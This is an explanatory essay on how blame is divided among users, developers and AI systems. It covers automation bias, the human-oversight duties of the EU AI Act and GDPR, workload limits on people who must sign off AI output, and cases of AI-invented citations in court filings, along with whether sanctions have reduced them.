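People tend to hold the user most responsible, but only by a small margin. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 815 Americans ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by their responsibility for harms in six short scenarios, from 1 (most responsible) to 3 (least). At the start of the study, the user's average rank was between 1.7 and 1.9, the developer or deployer's was about 2.0, and the AI's was about 2.2. Each would have averaged 2 if people had blamed all three equally, so participants did not excuse the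 companies. In one scenario, the user deliberately spread false news, so it was fair to blame him most.

Driving comes closer to the situation Elish describes. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* is about crashes that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid", in the words of its full title. The German loan officers also had no control over the AI's decisions, and some lost customers. But they partly created their own crumple zone, because they hid the AI and presented its rejections as banking judgements.

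Researchers could test Elish's claim directly in medicine by telling some readers that the doctor was free to change the AI's dose, others that she had ten seconds to do so, and others that the system gave it automatically. Readers would then rate the doctor, the hospital and the system's maker separately. If the doctor's rating barely fell as her control disappeared, that would be good evidence for the claim.

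### What these judgements reward

A doctor who expects these judgments has reasons to follow an AI whether or not it is right. Jurors are likely to judge her less harshly if she agreed with it, but her colleagues may think less of her for using it if they resemble the people who destroyed the bonuses.

These pressures apply to different choices. Jurors judged what a doctor did with an output she already had, while the British participants judged people for getting help in the first place. A doctor may therefore best protect her reputation by not using an optional AI, but once she has seen its recommendation, following it may be safest in court. If she followed both incentives, she would consult the AI too rarely and then override it too rarely.

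The radiology figures also give a radiologist a legal reason not to consult AI. If she is going to miss a bleed anyway, she is better off in court without an AI that would have found it. Similarly, the loan officers who chose not to see an AI's explanations could avoid learning something that would make their decision harder to defend. A jury might judge a radiologist more harshly for refusing to use a system her hospital provides, but the experiment didn't test that.

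She could also use the AI without telling anyone, as people often can at work. The workers Niszczota and Grützner studied couldn't, because others either saw how much they had used the model or read the workers' own reports of it. Keeping quiet is less practical in a hospital whose system records every output, because a patient's lawyer could ask for the record.

Patients and jurors both give radiologists reason to order more tests. Patients didn't mind when a radiologist was more cautious than the AI, and jurors judged her more harshly for dismissing an AI flag that proved correct. Her easiest defence is to order another scan whenever she or the AI sees something suspicious. That would catch some cancers earlier but also send more healthy people for scans they don't need.

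In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of the 20 health professionals interviewed worried about the legal implications of not following an AI's recommendation, while two thought AI could help them document why they had chosen a treatment. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with an AI. One also expected that if a psychiatrist trusted the AI and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault.

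## What happens when people must sign off AI output at work?

Many laws and employers make a named person responsible for an AI system's mistakes. That person reviews each output before anyone acts on it and has to explain any mistake that gets through. In American federal courts, for example, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for everything in it, even if a chatbot wrote most of it.

Requiring a person to sign off AI output gives a court or an unhappy customer somebody to question. It prevents mistakes only if the reviewer can find them and has a reason to look.

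### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed oversight rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or score people for credit. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, decline to use the system in a particular case, and stop it. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system's output automatically.

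The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. A bank like the German one, whose loan officers could not overrule the AI, would have to give somebody that power. Neither article sets how much time an overseer must have, though "support" might include it.

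A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though national or EU law can exempt police and border, migration and asylum authorities, who are among the most likely users. Adding a second person didn't reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator or in Chiang and colleagues' groups, but those people worked together. Two people who check separately, without seeing each other's answers, might do better.

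As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Many of the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them took effect six days earlier (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They were postponed partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

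Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that making overseers aware of automation bias is enough. The Act makes the supplier responsible for this, but many causes of the bias, such as workload, arise in the workplace. Their doubts fit the experiments by Skitka and by Kupfer and colleagues, in which warning people about a system's errors had only limited benefit.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and cases that a law authorises. The University of Hagen's project description, *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem*, notes that the article doesn't cover systems that only support a human decision. A bank might therefore hope to avoid the article by having an employee click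 "reject". The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in 2023, when it ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

### Responsibility on paper

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argued that if the oversight doesn't work, the policy makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and then lets the agency and the supplier blame the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here the rules assign the blame in advance.

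Ruschemeier and Hondrich argue that the law divides decisions into fully automated and human ones, and relies on the human ones to be fair and well reasoned. Someone who approves whatever the AI system recommends is legally making a human decision, but adds none of the judgement the law expects.

People who must sign off AI output may not have time to check it all. Suppose a benefits officer has to sign off 150 recommendations in a working day of seven and a half hours, which gives her three minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check 45 and has to approve the rest unchecked. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong and she picks cases at random, her checks will cover about two of the day's mistakes and she will sign off about five. A tribunal could find her careless in each of those five cases, although no officer could have avoided all the mistakes in the time available.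 Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) quotes Green as saying that real overseers often have tight schedules and many cases.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak automation bias, where someone doesn't look at contrary evidence within easy reach, from strong automation bias, where she sees the evidence and follows the system anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence, but argue that a mistake made under an unreasonable workload may not be automation bias at all. One of their examples is Lavender, an Israeli military system that listed potential targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some of them, and the paper regards the resulting killings as wrongful use of the system. That places at least part of the fault with whoever set the pace, which a sign-off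 rule is likely to miss.

Reviewers need information and power as well as time. An officer who sees only a score can't check it, however much time she has. If she can't change the result, finding a mistake makes her job more unpleasant without fixing the mistake.

### When review can work

These arguments may apply only to bad review. In Hondrich and Ruschemeier's own project, being able to verify an output is the minimum requirement for oversight. The project's University of Hagen poster, *Automation Bias als Rechtsproblem*, lists three factors that matter: how complicated the system is to verify, whether the user is able to verify it, and the user's working conditions. It adds that these factors don't compensate for each other. An expert with no time and a novice with plenty of time may both miss the same mistake.

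The best evidence that people can review AI output well comes from the child-protection workers Grimon and Mills studied. They had the information, authority and training to depart from the algorithm's score, and seeing the score improved their decisions. But American bail judges have great authority and often know things the algorithm doesn't, and most still did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Information, authority and training therefore look necessary for good review, but I don't expect them to guarantee it.

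Officials may also be less credulous than Green fears. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. People were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert, though they may have followed both too much. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants didn't show this tendency. The researchers suspect they were more cautious because they took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm against parents claiming childcare benefits.

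Jovchevski and colleagues propose building some friction into the system, with tools that ask users about their reasons or show them grounds for doubting the output. In Tao's study, students accepted fewer flawed suggestions when they had to write a reason for each decision, which is some evidence that this could help.

None of these studies varied time, information and authority separately. An agency could do so fairly cheaply by planting known errors in its officers' caseloads, then giving some officers half as many cases, others the underlying file, and others the power to change the result without asking a manager.

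### Invented citations in court

Courts keep receiving filings that cite cases an AI has made up, even though lawyers seem to have everything a reviewer needs. A lawyer can check whether a case exists in a minute or two and delete any citation she likes, and her opponent has a strong motive to expose her mistakes.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has kept *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court cases involving material invented by AI, since April 2025. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on the invented material. The list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

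Not every entry in the list involves a lawyer who was punished. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries as they stood on 12 October.

| American entries, 12 October 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| All | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Involving a lawyer | 587 |
| Lawyer entries with a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyer entries with a payment of more than $1 | 158 |
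| Median payment | $3,000 |
| Largest payment | $110,204 |

The payments include opponents' legal costs as well as fines. About one in five entries involving lawyers records a professional sanction, and some of the rest record only warnings. Lee (2026) keeps a similar list for Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, in which 64 of the 100 entries concern people without a lawyer. The list includes suspected cases, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI.

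One Delaware case shows that having an AI policy doesn't guarantee that people will check AI output. In January 2026, the defendants in a dispute over legal fees told the court that their opponents' brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer responsible, who headed his firm's AI subcommittee, admitted the next day that he had revised the brief with AI and hadn't verified the citations. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that he then filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. According to Brinsa, the court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself but did not penalize the firm, which already had rules on using AI and had trained more than 200 of its staff.

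Large firms make the same mistake. According to freeCodeCamp, OpenAI's outside lawyers filed an urgent brief in April 2026 with more than 40 false or garbled citations, which the other side's lawyers caught.

Judges seem to consider the conditions in which someone signed. In another Delaware case, a magistrate judge found three lawyers at fault but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third said he had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway. Several of the orders that Vaquill quotes also link the size of the penalty to how honest the lawyer was afterwards. An appeals court that fined one lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Her conduct resembles the defensive bolstering that Tetlock and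 colleagues described.

### A prosecutor, two judges, a consultancy and a police force

A senior prosecutor for England's Crown Prosecution Service also cited a case that didn't exist to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the case apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory.

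In July 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases spotted serious errors, including false quotations. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley that October, the judges explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for one ruling and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the other, and that both drafts had gone out under the judge's name before the usual checks. The judges tightened their procedures, and neither paid a fine.

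Deloitte's Australian firm charged the government about A$440,000 for a review of the system that automatically penalises jobseekers on welfare. After the review was published in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI*, reported a similar problem at KPMG.

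In the police case, the mistake contributed to a decision about the public. West Midlands Police gave Birmingham's safety advisers an intelligence report on fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, and the advisers barred the fans from a match in November 2025. The report mentioned an earlier match against West Ham that had never taken place. When MPs questioned the chief constable, he said the force didn't use AI for this. He corrected himself in January 2026, after the fans had missed their match, and said the reference to the West Ham match had come from Microsoft Copilot. He retired within days, after the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him. Her complaints also covered the force's wider handling of the evidence.

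### What caught mistakes can and cannot tell us

These cases show that qualified people can put their names to AI output without checking it, even when checking would be quick and a mistake would be very embarrassing. This can happen when a junior employee drafts the work and a senior one signs it without looking, when a deadline is close, or when a search engine's AI answer looks like an ordinary search result.

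These cases can't show how often reviewers miss fake citations. In most of them, an outsider found the mistake after the reviewer had missed it. Databases of such cases leave out the fake citations that reviewers caught and deleted, as well as those that nobody noticed, so they aren't evidence that internal review never works.

Estimating the rate of invented citations requires checking all citations or a random sample. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It conservatively estimates that 146,932 citations were invented in 2025 alone, and preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. Scientists answer for their references too, but their readers have less reason than an opposing lawyer to look each one up. A similar audit of court filings would be straightforward, since it would only require looking up every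 case cited in a few thousand randomly chosen filings and counting the invented ones.

### Have sanctions been followed by fewer cases?

AI hallucination cases kept increasing after the first famous sanction, a $5,000 penalty in New York in June 2023. Simon Willison, a programmer who wrote about that case at the time, had hoped the publicity would teach other professionals to be careful, but he called that hope naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's list rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that the whole list grew from 149 to 690 cases in the second half of 2025.

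The increase in cases doesn't prove that the sanctions failed, because many more people were using AI. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs one year, 5% of them cite an invented case, and courts catch a fifth of those, or 10 briefs. If lawyers file 10,000 such briefs the next year, only 2% cite an invented case, and courts still catch a fifth, they will catch 40. The number caught has quadrupled although lawyers have become much more careful.

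The number of cases began to fall in 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Some of that fall is probably due to delays in adding cases to the list. The list had 1,633 cases in late June, according to freeCodeCamp, and has gained about 700 since, but only 493 cases are assigned to the quarters after June. If the quarters go by the date of the court's decision, about 200 older decisions were added late, and just 86 late additions would bring the third quarter up to the first quarter's current total. The fourth-quarter figure will probably rise the most.

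Charlotin credits the fall, if it is real, mostly to better AI models and tools. That would be good for courts, but it wouldn't mean that lawyers check more. They might check less, since a tool that rarely invents cases gives them less reason to look. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to catch. Anyone can quickly find out that a case doesn't exist, but the Delaware lawyer's cases were real, and his opponents had to read them to discover that he had described them wrongly.

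The usual penalty may also be too small to change much by itself. If a brief has a 2% chance of containing an invented case, a $3,000 fine makes skipping the check cost a lawyer at most $60 on average. If the check takes an hour, she could bill $300 for other work in that time. Losing a client or her right to practise would cost her far more than the fine. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. If courts regularly suspended lawyers, and filings with invented cases then fell faster among lawyers than among people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose, that would be much better evidence that sanctions work.
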